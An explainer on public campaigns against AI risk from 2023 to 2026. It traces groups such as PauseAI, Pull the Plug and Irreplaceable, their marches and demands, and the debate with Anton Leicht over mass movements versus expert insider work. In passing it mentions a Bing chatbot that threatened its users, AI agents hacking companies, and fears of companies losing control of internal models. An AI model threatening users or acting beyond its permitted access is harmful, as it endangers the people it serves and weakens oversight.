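# Public advocacy and mobilisation against AI risk: whether they are warranted and whether they work

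## What is being asked for, and who is asking

Public advocacy on AI risk is the organised effort to persuade or force governments and companies to treat artificial intelligence as dangerous. It took its present shape in 2023, when researchers and company heads signed public warnings. By the end of 2026 it included national campaign groups, a walkout across US cities and a series of marches in London. Some participants want companies to stop building more capable systems, because they think such systems could kill everyone. Others want a say over a technology that they believe is already taking away their work, water or privacy. Many people who also fear extinction think marching about it is a mistake.

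*Advocacy* covers any organised attempt to change what governments or companies do, including private lobbying. The AI industry does it too. In August 2025, industry backers launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (US political funds that may spend without limit on elections but may not give to candidates), with more than $100 million, according to *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, an article in the AI policy news site Transformer. *Mobilisation* is the part of advocacy that involves getting large numbers of people to act together, through votes, protests, petitions, strikes or boycotts.

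Campaigners distinguish between an *inside game* and an *outside game*, though one organisation can play both. The inside game seeks change through expert advice, private meetings and jobs in companies or government, and the AI safety movement played it for most of its history. For example, a researcher might join a frontier company (one that builds the most capable models) and argue there for more spending on safety. The outside game puts public pressure on decision-makers, as when marchers gather outside OpenAI to demand that its chief executive endorse a halt.

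*Existential risk from AI* is the chance that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Most of the worry concerns *superintelligence*, AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks. In a September 2026 post, Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* quotes that post to would-be protesters. *Present harms* are damage AI already does or is about to do. In Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!*, for example, a maker of picture books said that AI companies scrape her community's work, regurgitate it and replace the people who made it.

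*Salience* is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, as distinct from what they think about it. In autumn 2023, a poll by YouGov and the campaign group ControlAI found that 60% of people in the UK endorsed a global ban on AI smarter than humans (Campaign for AI Safety, 2023). That is a measure of opinion, since someone can sincerely support a ban but vote on rents and hospital waiting lists, and never raise the ban with an MP.

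### Three claims in one argument

Felix de Simone, an organising director at PauseAI US, told Transformer that climate campaigners learned decades ago not to trust industry, and that some people in AI safety still sort the companies into good guys and bad guys. From there, the argument for a mass movement tends to combine three claims: the companies are the problem, campaigners must therefore rouse the public, and a roused public will win. Any of these could be false while the others are true.

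Whether powerful interests make AI more dangerous depends on how companies, investors and governments actually behave. Whether it is right to rouse the public is an ethical question, which depends on how sure campaigners must be before frightening people and on whether people deserve a voice regardless of what experts think. Whether rousing the public changes anything is a question of cause and effect, and the evidence comes from polls, votes and the record of earlier movements.

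Someone can accept that the industry's $100 million in election money will tilt the rules and still think public mobilisation would not help. She might agree with the writer Anton Leicht, who argued in September 2025 that crude messages would probably come to dominate a mass AI safety movement and burden the policy debate with unworkable proposals. She would then see the industry's strength as a reason for advocates to use their limited credibility carefully.

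It is also coherent to march without believing that the industry is corrupt. Anadolu Agency's *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore*, a report on a London march in November 2026, quotes a 60-year-old protester, Alastair, who called AI development a crazy race that nobody will win. Such a race can be deadly even if everyone in it means well. A PauseAI (2026) press release notes that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has said he would support a pause in principle, and the group wants other chief executives to say the same. If that is the situation, the executives are more trapped than malicious, and public pressure might help them get out of the race.

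Whether advocacy is right is also a separate question from whether it works. The British group Pull the Plug wants legally binding citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people hear evidence and decide how AI should develop. Transformer notes that earlier movements on climate and the economy made the same demand and rarely got far with it. The case for assemblies rests largely on people's claim to a say, so it would hold even if assemblies did nothing to lower the risk of extinction. Conversely, a campaign that scared people with inflated numbers could win its law and still have wronged them.

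### From two people to several hundred

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. That May the Center for AI Safety, another US non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed the statement, and their companies continued to build AI systems.

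PauseAI formed in 2023 to call for a *pause*, meaning a halt, usually by law or treaty, to building more capable AI until stated safety conditions are met. Alistair Stewart organised its first British protest that year outside DeepMind's London office, and Joseph Miller, now the director of PauseAI UK, joined him. "There were just the two of us," Miller told Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*. They set up a table and a banner and handed out academic papers and chocolate brownies, according to Westminster Extra's *Warning… 'governments are racing ahead' with AI*. By October 2023 the organisers had announced protests in seven places across six countries, in a post titled *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever*. They called another for 1 November at Bletchley Park, where the British government was about to host an international summit on AI safety.

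The crowds stayed small for two more years. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, attributed this to temperament, saying that people who truly understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting." PauseAI's London protest in the summer of 2025 still drew only a few dozen people. Some campaigners lost patience that year. The research group Social Change Lab published a report criticising AI advocacy as expert-driven, slow and cut off from public energy, and a handful of activists went on hunger strike. Late in the year Harry Atkinson, a former story editor in film, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, set up Pull the Plug, which they intended from the start as a popular movement.

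The march of 28 February 2026 was several times that size. PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug organised it together, and it went from OpenAI's London office through King's Cross to the offices of Google and Meta. PauseAI reports more than 300 marchers. Transformer, which had a reporter there, estimates 300 at the peak and cites Pull the Plug's figure of 500 for the whole day, including the discussion that followed. A volunteer writing in Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) remembered "thousands". The figure near 300 is the most reliable for the march itself, since organisers seldom undercount their own crowds and the reporter's estimate matches theirs. The marchers can't all be counted as supporters of a pause, because the two groups brought roughly equal numbers and Pull the Plug campaigns mainly on present harms.

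In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that AI could cause human extinction, newspapers ran stories about AI agents hacking companies, and tens of thousands of people signed up with PauseAI UK within days, as Foot reports. Signing up takes little effort, though, and street protests grew more slowly. On 17 September, Stop the AI Race held a rally in San Francisco outside Dreamforce, a large software conference. Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, put the turnout at about two dozen.

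KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reports a crowd of about two dozen outside OpenAI's San Francisco office on 20 October, the day of a national walkout. Irreplaceable, a non-profit that climate activists, civil rights leaders and union leaders had launched in August, organised rallies in 50 US cities and college campuses. Students in the Boston area planned to walk out for a national freeze on AI development and greater public oversight, according to Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026). If all 50 crowds had been the size of San Francisco's, the total would have been about 1,200 people. Some were surely larger and others smaller, so the evidence for the walkout's breadth is stronger than the evidence for its size.

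Estimates of attendance at PauseAI UK's march of 21 November range from "hundreds" to about 1,000. Anadolu Agency's *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*, published the next day, reports that hundreds of people walked from the BBC to Downing Street. The agency's later report, which quotes several marchers by name, repeats that figure. The higher number comes from *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026), a short item on a minor AI news site. The same sentence includes PauseAI's description of the rally as its largest to date, so the 1,000 may well be the organisers' figure too. If "largest to date" is right, the crowd was bigger than February's 300. The safest estimate is several hundred, with 1,000 as the upper end.

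Two weeks later, on 5 December, hundreds more people walked from the BBC to Downing Street in the March Against the Machines, which Pull the Plug organised with Extinction Rebellion. *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech* (Mills and Royle, 2026), a sympathetic account in the left-wing paper Socialist Worker, also puts the turnout in the hundreds. The route was much the same as in November, but the grievances were quite different. November's marchers had talked to Anadolu about extinction, and one of them wanted an immediate moratorium on training the largest systems. In December, 35 people came by coach from north Devon to object to a data centre near Great Torrington, and a student spoke about graduating into a stagnant economy with widespread unemployment.

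PauseAI has certainly grown, from two people in 2023 to a few dozen in mid-2025, about 300 in February 2026 and probably more in November. Miller describes this growth as an exponential curve that tracks the progress of AI, but many other curves would fit these four rough figures, one of which belongs partly to another organisation.

### The groups and their demands

Six groups come up again and again. They overlap in membership and sometimes share a platform, but their demands are not interchangeable.

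| Group | What it demands | Tactics |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | A global pause on frontier research until people know how to build powerful AI safely | Marches, petitions, lobbying; forbids illegal acts |
| Stop AI | A permanent ban on building superintelligence | Civil disobedience, including blocking company entrances; condemns violence |
| ControlAI | A ban on building superintelligence | Polls, advertising, briefings for legislators |
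| Pull the Plug | Regulation, and binding citizens' assemblies on AI | Marches and public assemblies; non-violent |
| Irreplaceable | A freeze on AI development while the public and Congress set rules | Walkouts, rallies, petitions |
| Stop the AI Race | An end to the race between companies; partner in Irreplaceable's call for a freeze | Rallies at company offices and industry events |

The proposed "pause", "freeze" and "ban" differ in how long they would last. PauseAI's halt would end once developers knew how to make powerful AI safe, which might take decades. Irreplaceable's freeze, as KQED describes it, is meant to give the public and Congress time to set guardrails. Stop AI's ban would have no end date. Congress could therefore pass a weak AI law next spring and claim to have met the terms of the freeze, without bringing pause campaigners any closer to their goal.

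The groups also address their demands to different people. In February PauseAI wanted chief executives to endorse a pause publicly, as a first step towards binding international regulation. Irreplaceable wants federal legislation. On *March Against The Machines*, the sign-up page for the February march, Pull The Plug asks the British government to fund the citizens' assemblies. Its home page, *Let People Control AI*, lists complaints about misinformation, surveillance, copyright theft and the spread of data centres. A pause on frontier research would leave most of these problems untouched, because the chatbots already on sale would stay on sale.

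Lurken thinks the two camps can still work together. She told Transformer that campaigners can talk about both AI's current effects on people's lives and less likely but very serious futures, without treating them as competing concerns. Irreplaceable has gone furthest in combining the two. Its walkout page puts AI researchers' warnings of extinction above complaints about stolen work, lost jobs and a wrecked climate, and its partners include Stop the AI Race, a nurses' union, Food & Water Watch and the youth climate group Sunrise Movement.

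The groups disagree about whether to break the law. PauseAI and several others forbid it, while Stop AI's members have risked arrest at OpenAI's offices. PauseAI and Stop AI both condemn violence. A less prominent disagreement is whether a polite afternoon march puts any pressure on a company. Michaël Trazzi told Transformer that it doesn't. He fasted outside DeepMind's London office for a week in 2025, after a brief PauseAI protest had left him frustrated. He said protesters put pressure on companies by coming back every day and "by actually being annoying."

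## The case for a mass movement

People who want a mass movement on AI risk disagree about how annoying it should be, but they argue for having one in much the same way. As premises and a conclusion, the argument runs:

1. Companies that build advanced AI expose everyone to a grave risk.
2. The people who profit from doing so will not stop on their own.
3. Most of the public already wants more caution.
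4. Safeguards that insiders win through private access are easy to reverse.
5. So people who want the risk reduced must organise the public to put pressure on companies and governments.

What companies will do, what the public wants and how long insiders' gains last are empirical questions, but the claim about risk is partly moral. It depends on the probability of a catastrophe, which is a factual question but very hard to answer, and on how much danger a company may expose strangers to without asking them, which is a moral one. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK told Foot that, without a pause, a 10% chance of extinction was "somewhat optimistic". The argument made by Holly Elmore of PauseAI US would hold at a much lower probability. She wants companies to have to prove that their AI is safe, and she thinks that at present everyone else has to prove that it is dangerous. If she is right about the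 burden of proof, ignorance about the risk is a reason not to build.

The conclusion also assumes that it is acceptable to alarm people about something this uncertain, and that pressure works. Advocates mostly defend the second assumption with historical examples. *Explaining the Joke*, an essay that condenses Elmore's case, cites the campaigns against slavery and for women's suffrage, civil rights and Prohibition. It calls Prohibition a bad policy but includes it because the campaigners got what they asked for. These examples show that such campaigns can succeed, but not how often they fail.

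### Why not wait for the companies?

Advocates often compare AI companies to oil companies. Felix de Simone, who worked in environmental policy before he joined PauseAI US, told Transformer that firms like Exxon "knowingly lied about the effects of fossil fuels", and that every frontier company is now in "the same race to the bottom". The comparison is imperfect because Exxon, on de Simone's account, hid what it knew, whereas the heads of the leading AI companies signed a public warning about extinction in 2023. That arguably makes them harder to persuade, since they have already acknowledged the danger and carried on.

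The neuroscientist Erik Hoel drew the same comparison in February 2023, after Microsoft released a Bing chatbot that threatened its users. In The Intrinsic Perspective's *I am Bing, and I am evil*, he wrote that politely asking AI companies to spare humanity had worked about as well as asking Exxon to stop drilling. He asked readers to imagine someone in 1970 who was fully convinced of the danger of climate change but had no workable plan and excellent reasons to think countries would never cooperate. Hoel thinks activism was still the right choice, and that people worried about AI should copy what climate activists do, "which is basically panic, lobbying, and outrage." He thought plans could come later, when the details of the technology were clearer. He ruled out violence, which he considers immoral and certain to backfire.

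Hoel expected this to work because only a handful of companies could afford to build the most capable models, and he expected the cost to stay high. In a follow-up, The Intrinsic Perspective's *How to navigate the AI apocalypse as a sane person*, he called these companies a very small target for public and legal pressure, and pointed out that Microsoft, unlike a nuclear power, has no army. By then he had the beginnings of a plan, which was to slow the companies down by making them legally responsible for whatever their AI produces.

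The 1970 analogy is less encouraging than Hoel makes it. Climate activists have had more than fifty years, and he gives humanity a grade of D for its performance on the problem. The British campaign against slavery, Miller's favourite precedent, was also slow to change the law. Miller told Transformer that abolitionists changed the public's mind very quickly, even though slavery was embedded in the economy and costly to end. But Parliament didn't ban the slave trade until 1807, twenty years after the abolition committee was founded, and slavery itself lasted about three decades more. Both campaigns took too long to be an encouraging precedent for someone who expects superintelligence within ten years.

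De Simone said that a pause already has popular support in America, and that PauseAI's job is to "channel it into action". Polls do tend to find majorities for regulation. The research group Social Change Lab is less sure that this support amounts to a grievance. Its 2025 article in the activist magazine Waging Nonviolence, *Where is the AI safety movement?*, describes people as "more infatuated with AI than fearful of it." Both could be right, because someone who tells a pollster that AI needs stricter laws may still enjoy using ChatGPT.

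### The insiders' record

Insider advocacy has produced real policy. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required transparency from AI developers. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, included transparency rules and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) that safety advocates inside regulatory bodies had pushed for. But Donald Trump later rescinded Biden's order. European lawmakers have delayed and cut back the AI Act's key provisions, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 essay by a newcomer to AI safety.

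Advocates of a mass movement argue that both reversals happened because insiders had persuaded the people in office but had not built a body of voters who would notice a repeal and punish it. One president can cancel another's executive order with a signature, so the AI Act is stronger evidence for this view. It was a full statute, which is what insiders usually recommend after losing an executive order, and lawmakers still weakened it within two years. Amba Kak, who co-directs the AI Now Institute and works mainly on present harms, reached a similar conclusion about her own organisation's focus on government policy. In AI Now Institute's *Facing a changing industry, AI activists rethink their strategy*, she says that such efforts will fail unless campaigners build power from below.

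The two cases are good evidence that insiders' gains are fragile, but weaker evidence that a mass movement would have protected those gains. Trump also withdrew the United States from the Paris climate agreement twice, despite one of the largest protest movements in the world. And some insider work lasts. Britain's AI Security Institute, which Transformer counts among the inside game's successes, survived a change of government in 2024.

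In *AI is on the march*, a Social Change Lab report on what a movement would need, Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel (2025) describe the existing one as small, based mostly in rich countries, and split between people who work on present harms and people who fear extinction. They argue that social movements may suit AI particularly well because the technology is fast, unpredictable and wide-ranging, and they want donors to pay for coordination and decentralised organising. According to an AI-generated abstract of their report, civic safety work receives under 0.1% of global AI funding. If that total includes what companies spend on building AI, almost any campaign would look tiny beside it. Social Change Lab also isn't neutral, since its director uses *How to mobilize people on AI risk* to ask donors for $52,750 to test campaign messages.

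The Waging Nonviolence article lists five ingredients of a successful movement: grievances, trigger events, leaders with a story to tell, resources, and political opportunities. In mid-2025, a movement on AI was short of nearly all of them. Hollywood writers had struck over AI scripts, and activists had rallied around Robert Williams, a Black man in Detroit whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition error, but nobody had connected the two causes. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had warned of the end of humanity, but news coverage had moved on to other topics.

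### Three versions of the argument

The broadest version of the case calls for a coalition of everyone AI harms. Social Change Lab wants campaigners to link the writers' strike and the wrongful arrests to insiders' warnings about extinction. Pull the Plug organises this way. Its form for joining the December march, *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, lets people choose a climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union or student bloc.

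Alex McCoy, who works on coalitions with the left at the advocacy group Humans First, says in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (spring 2026) that AI safety can never match the industry's money and influence by persuasion alone, so it needs allies who have power of their own. Nurses' unions can strike and parents can vote on a scale that researchers cannot match. McCoy also thinks that people whom AI is already hurting will fight hardest. He describes the problems with jobs, surveillance, children's safety and data centres as symptoms, and a set of unaccountable billionaires as the disease. Cathy Rogers, who co-wrote the Social Change Lab report, is unsure whether the groups working on AI could ever agree on a goal comparable to the climate movement's. That movement can include both shareholders and road-blockers because they all want to slow and reverse global heating.

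Others want **a movement devoted to extinction risk**. PauseAI's international organisation comes closest. It avoids aligning itself with general anti-AI feeling and requires national chapters to stick to a shared message, with a pause as the only public demand. Supporters of this approach worry that a broad coalition could win a great deal without reducing the risk of extinction. Artists might get compensation and towns a veto over data centres, while companies went on building superintelligence on schedule. The narrow focus leaves PauseAI with a smaller pool of recruits.

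Gabriel Alfour, who devised ControlAI's plan for approaching legislators directly, thinks the main task is **informing people rather than persuading them**. In Alfour (2026), *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, he argues that most voters and politicians have never heard that AI might cause human extinction, or what preventing superintelligence would take. In his view, AI policy groups have acted as though people had heard the case and needed winning over, so they worried about respectability and the Overton window, the range of opinions a politician can voice without losing credibility. Alfour would use advertisements to get the public's attention and cold emails to get politicians', then tell them plainly about the danger. Experts warned him that politicians couldn't be told such things, but he says ControlAI's meetings with British lawmakers have proved them wrong.

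If most people have never heard of the danger, they can't already want protection from it, and their support for "regulation" in polls must be about something else. Alfour therefore has to rely on the weaker claim that people would want caution once someone told them about the danger. He also needs less of a movement, since an informed legislator might act without any marches.

According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), all the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views across 2025 and early 2026, while one paid collaboration with a popular creator drew 1.6 million. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, speaks of a "massive awareness gap". The figures are good evidence that a campaign can buy attention, but they don't show what viewers did afterwards. John Sherman, a former television producer who now runs the AI Risk Network, told Transformer that the task is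 to persuade people "that they can make a difference." If he is right, someone could watch and believe every one of those videos and still do nothing because she thinks the outcome is already settled.

### What a small protest is for

Most AI protests have been far smaller than the London marches of 2026. Organisers of the smaller protests cannot expect two dozen people to force a company to stop, so they must have another aim.

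One purpose of a protest is to signal commitment. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that movements impress the powerful by displaying worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. A small crowd lacks numbers but can still display the other three. Standing outside an office block on a wet Saturday takes more effort than signing a petition, and a legislator can infer that people who make that effort will also remember the issue when they vote.

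A small protest can also recruit people and keep an organisation alive until it has more to do. The Waging Nonviolence article argues that dramatic events amplify existing movements and seldom create new ones. It cites Greta Thunberg, who was alone outside the Swedish parliament in 2018 before millions of students joined her strikes. Similarly, PauseAI UK already existed when Jacob Coxon's resignation made the news, so newly alarmed people had somewhere to sign up. It is much harder to tell whether the earlier protests had made anyone more likely to be alarmed.

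Finally, protests can **show politicians that they have public support**. *Explaining the Joke* reports that politicians are surprisingly receptive in private, but want to know that constituents will back them if they take the lead. According to PauseAI, the MEP Saskia Bricmont said at its Brussels conference in February 2026 that she agreed with the group, and asked for more public support. Another briefing would add little for a politician in her position, who already agrees but needs to be able to show that voters support her.

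All three mechanisms can work in reverse. A politician who sees a tiny crowd, for example, may conclude that hardly anyone cares. The crowd's make-up matters too. Transformer's reporter estimated that between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, nearly all white and mostly men, attended a March 2026 rally outside Anthropic's San Francisco office. One sign alluded to the phrase OpenAI's board used when it dismissed Sam Altman in 2023. A passer-by could easily have taken the rally for a dispute within the industry. The value of small protests therefore depends heavily on whether they lead to larger ones.

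### Recruits who care mainly about jobs

A growing movement will attract people who worry about their wages and have never thought about superintelligence. Sherman would welcome them. His own main concern is extinction, but he thinks campaigners have to "take side roads to get to the destination", and that those who refuse are stuck. PauseAI's chapters have tried this approach with a campaign called "AI is not just coming for your job", which starts with unemployment and moves on to catastrophe.

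Some opponents inside AI safety object on principle. A reader commenting on Transformer's article argued that unemployment is a governance problem unrelated to safety, and that it makes no sense to put the worst-affected people first when extinction would affect everyone equally. Others have a practical worry. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who moved into AI safety, expects passionate people who poorly understand the problem to overwhelm any alliance with broader anti-AI groups. He gave data centres' water use as an example of an issue where the two sides struggle to agree even on the facts.

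De Simone's compromise is to admit people whatever their reasons, provided they support PauseAI's proposed solutions. That works well as long as a pause is the only thing on offer. But suppose a government offered a generous package for displaced workers on condition that the movement dropped its demand for a pause. If 45,000 of the movement's 50,000 members had joined over jobs, they would probably accept. Without them, though, the movement would have had only 5,000 members, and no government would have bargained with it.

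## The case for experts and narrow campaigns instead

Anton Leicht would not build the movement of 50,000. He is a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, and used to work in German politics, lobbying and AI policy, according to Roots of Progress' profile *Anton Leicht*. He thinks advanced AI carries serious risks and wants governments to regulate it. But in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), he urged donors and established organisations to keep away from movement-building. He argued that a movement would endanger the public support AI safety already had, which nobody had manufactured, and the trust officials placed in its experts.

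He objects to organisations deliberately assembling people who are worried about AI into a political force they can use, but not to worried people writing to their senator.

### Demands that go out of date

Good AI policy has to change as the technology changes, and Leicht thinks large movements are bad at adapting. Their members commit to vague ideas and specific demands, and judge success by whether the demands are met. A small group of experts can drop a proposal once it stops making sense, but a movement leader who does the same seems to members to be betraying them.

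One of his examples is a limit of 10²⁵ operations on the computation used to train a model. Suppose a movement formed in 2023 had won a law against training anything larger, and that better methods halve the computation needed for a given level of ability each year. A model that needed 8 × 10²⁵ operations in 2023 would need only 10²⁵ by 2026, and a company could train it legally. The company could also stay under the limit in training and then let the finished model compute for longer on each question, which often gives better answers. The law would still be in force but would no longer prevent what its supporters feared. To repair it, organisers would have to persuade those supporters to campaign again for a lower limit.

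A limit might speed this process up, since a company that can't use more computing power has a stronger reason to get more out of what it has. When the limit ended, the company could combine its new methods with much more hardware, and its models might improve suddenly. *AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats such jumps as the main source of danger, because researchers would have less time to test and correct a system. The objection is reasonable, but companies already work hard on efficiency, and a pause would also take away revenue and the large experiments that show whether a new method works. A pause that covered research as well as training would meet more of the objection, though it would be harder to enforce.

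Leicht contrasts AI safety with the Leave campaign, which won Britain's 2016 referendum on the European Union. Leave united people who disliked the EU for many reasons behind one demand. Leicht thinks nobody could have redirected them to another cause, and he cites the weak results of the anti-EU party UKIP after the referendum as evidence. He says AI safety has no demand as big or as simple, and that whistleblower protection does not draw large crowds.

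UKIP's share of the vote collapsed from 12.6% in 2015 to 1.8% in 2017. But its former leader, Nigel Farage, now leads Reform UK, which won about 14% in 2024 with a campaign centred on immigration. So a coalition of this kind can take up a new demand, at least one close to what its voters already wanted.

The Leave campaign also illustrates the best reply to Leicht, which is that a movement can supply a simple goal and let experts draft the details. Voters chose only whether to remain or leave. Officials then spent years revising proposals on customs and the Irish border, which Leave voters didn't have to follow. A movement could likewise demand that nobody build superintelligence until developers can show it is safe, and let specialists set the computing limits. The EU's AI Act already separates the basic rule from the technical details. It places extra duties on developers of models trained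 with more than 10²⁵ operations, but the European Commission can change that figure without a new law. The drawback of a simple demand is that it leaves so much unsettled. British politicians fought for more than three years over which kind of Brexit people had voted for.

Leicht also argues that a movement is hard to steer because its members can't see whether they are winning. Road safety campaigners can count deaths. If seat belts don't reduce them enough, the campaigners can turn to speed limits, and their supporters will understand why. Campaigners against AI risk have no similar way to track the chance of human extinction, and some apparent victories might even increase it. If a company responded to pressure by keeping its most advanced model for internal use, protesters would probably celebrate, but the model would still exist and fewer outsiders could study it. Experts can't measure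 the chance of extinction either. Their only advantage here is that they can change course more easily when they suspect they are wrong.

### Allies who want something else

Leicht doubts that arguments about losing control of AI can attract enough people to build a movement, and the evidence so far supports him. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that extinction was the least mobilising of the AI harms tested in Social Change Lab's March 2026 trial with 3,467 British adults. Organisers will therefore recruit people through job losses, the environment and dislike of technology companies. Leicht expects these concerns to take over the movement, because they are easier to campaign on and politicians already know how to talk about them.

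He gave an example in an interview with the podcast ChinaTalk before the 2026 midterm elections. If AI pushed unemployment to 10%, he said, people would demand a halt to its use in workplaces, but not necessarily to its development. A company could comply by withdrawing its AI agents from sale while running them internally to build better ones. Leicht thinks the most frightening scenarios involve these internal models, which someone might steal or the company might lose control of.

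By March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had proposed a bill for a moratorium on building data centres. In *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht argued that its support came from the populist wings of both parties, which rarely get anything through the Senate. To pass, it would need backing from many groups whose causes have more supporters than preventing extinction does. He expected those groups to drop the demands that were hard to achieve, above all an enforceable international treaty, and to claim a win before the presidential primaries. The United States would then pause alone, and money and researchers would move to countries where American voters have no influence. Leicht thinks that would be worse than no pause.

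*Contra Leicht on AI pauses*, a rebuttal from spring 2026, objects that this outcome requires extinction campaigners to have "precisely enough power to mess things up" and too little to shape the law. A reader pointed out that the bill would ban exports of advanced chips to countries without comparable protections. Leicht had already discussed the export ban and thought it inadequate, because chip production could move abroad and other countries could pool the chips they already have. Junior partners in a coalition often have the limited kind of power Leicht describes. Campaigners who make up a tenth of a movement might well give it its most memorable slogan and still lose every argument about the text of a bill.

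Minh Nguyen worries that safety advocates and their new allies would not agree on the facts, which would make this harder to manage. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told Transformer that many technical and policy people underestimate the public's ability to understand complex topics. She may be right, but that doesn't fully answer Nguyen's worry. Organisers who know that a claim about water use is exaggerated may keep repeating it because it brings people in.

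Other critics say that PauseAI copies climate protest without the scientific consensus that gave climate protest authority. Extinction Rebellion launched in October 2018, the month the UN's climate panel published its report on 1.5°C of warming. No comparable body has reached agreement on AI. Erik Hoel's example of an imagined climate activist in 1970 suggests that campaigners can be right before a consensus forms. But another activist in 1970 might have felt just as certain after reading Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb*, which wrongly predicted that hundreds of millions of people would soon starve. A scientific consensus helps outsiders judge which campaigners are more likely to be right.

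Expert opinion on AI has moved since Leicht's first essay. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) reports that by mid-September 2026 nearly 1,400 employees of frontier companies had called for tools that would make it possible to slow automated AI research. These employees agree that the ability to slow down would be useful, a much weaker claim than that AI will probably kill everyone.

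### Support that looks bought

*Astroturfing* means presenting a funded campaign as if it were spontaneous public feeling. Leicht thinks that even an honest movement would be accused of it, because politicians treat a crowd as evidence of wider public opinion. If a senator hears from 5,000 opponents of AI, they matter to her mainly as a sign that many more people feel the same way. If she then learns that a foundation paid to recruit and organise them, she can infer very little about anyone else's views. Leicht fears that she would also start to discount people who had called her office unprompted, like those whose opposition helped to defeat a federal moratorium on state AI laws in 2025.

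Protests would also harm experts. Few people know the arguments for AI safety in any detail, so a protest may be the first they hear of the subject, and opponents can blame researchers for whatever the protesters do. Leicht accepts that radicals sometimes help moderates, but says this happens only if the public can tell the two apart, which is difficult when the same donors fund both.

Experts who avoid street protests have still faced attacks. In September 2026, Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) attacked METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, over its chief executive's politics and its work with the RAND Corporation. The same month, Johnston's *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026) described social media accounts that accused people who warn about AI of running a paid influence campaign.

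### Narrow groups and quiet bargaining

Leicht's alternative to a single movement is a mix of organisations that each speak for a particular group about a particular problem. His model is Encode, a youth advocacy group that made progress by campaigning for legislation on child sexual abuse material. Unions could do the same on working conditions, and artists on copyright. Politicians would know whom each group represented. A single-issue group is also harder to take over, and its mistakes would not reflect on safety researchers.

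The obvious weakness is that none of these issues is extinction. A union that wins limits on automated hiring has no reason to campaign against superintelligence. In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, Leicht (2026) suggests writing rules for advanced AI into laws on popular subjects. A child safety law, for example, could require companies to test chatbots for deception and flattery instead of checking users' ages, and the same tests would be useful for far more capable systems. This could work where a popular complaint and a catastrophic risk have a common cause, but it is hard to imagine a child safety bill governing AI systems that design their own successors.

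For those risks Leicht relies on the inside game, which he defended at length in *Seductive Salience* in April 2026. When an issue becomes salient, he argues, what happens to it depends on things like inflation and the popularity of whoever has taken it up. He thinks that risk is sometimes worth taking, because large-scale redistribution to people who lose their jobs will never pass quietly, and a coalition formed to block a bill only has to agree to oppose it. But a slightly flawed treaty or safety rule could do more harm than having none, so he wants experts and companies to settle those matters before politicians have taken positions on them.

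Experts working inside companies and governments can win things that public protesters could hardly ask for. Transformer credits safety researchers at frontier companies with securing a significant share of computing power for research on alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what people intend. It also credits Britain's AI Security Institute with inspiring similar bodies in other countries. But some people fear that companies use this work to look responsible while they build ever more powerful models. Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that effective altruism, a philanthropic movement closely involved in AI safety, has grown too close to the companies. People whose influence depends on a company's goodwill can ask for more testing, but will find it much harder to ask the company to stop building these models.

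Leicht proposes that governments start with transparency rules, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, then build up a market of independent auditors, and finally pass narrow laws to fix whatever problems the auditors find. *Contra Leicht on AI pauses* asks what happens if the auditors find that a system is too dangerous to build at all. Leicht replies in effect that nobody yet knows enough about the technology to commit to drastic action. He thinks his plan could be in place within months to years, which is reasonable if one expects decades of gradual progress but may be too slow if one expects superintelligence by 2030.

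He admits that his approach delays the public's say, and writes that this keeps him up at night. He argues that elected representatives are entitled to try to work out a solution, and that voters can judge the results afterwards. Most laws come about that way. This defence is weakest for human extinction, the risk that worries safety advocates most, because no voters would be left to judge the results.

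### Who fills the space if campaigners stay out?

Advocates of a movement reply that industry lobbyists will be in those quiet meetings too. Modest demands drafted by experts can also fail. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, which mainly required the largest developers to write safety plans and submit to audits, after many technology companies lobbied against it. In *I was Zohran's campaign manager*, themayadecline (2026), who managed Zohran Mamdani's general election campaign for mayor of New York, argues that any rule strong enough to reduce the risk of extinction will also reduce profits, so campaigners should not expect help from any frontier company.

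Leicht thinks companies will compromise if they understand their own interests, because refusing moderate rules now will bring harsher, populist ones later. But this threat will only move companies that expect a popular backlash. His strategy of working from the inside therefore depends on other people continuing to mobilise the public, or at least seeming likely to.

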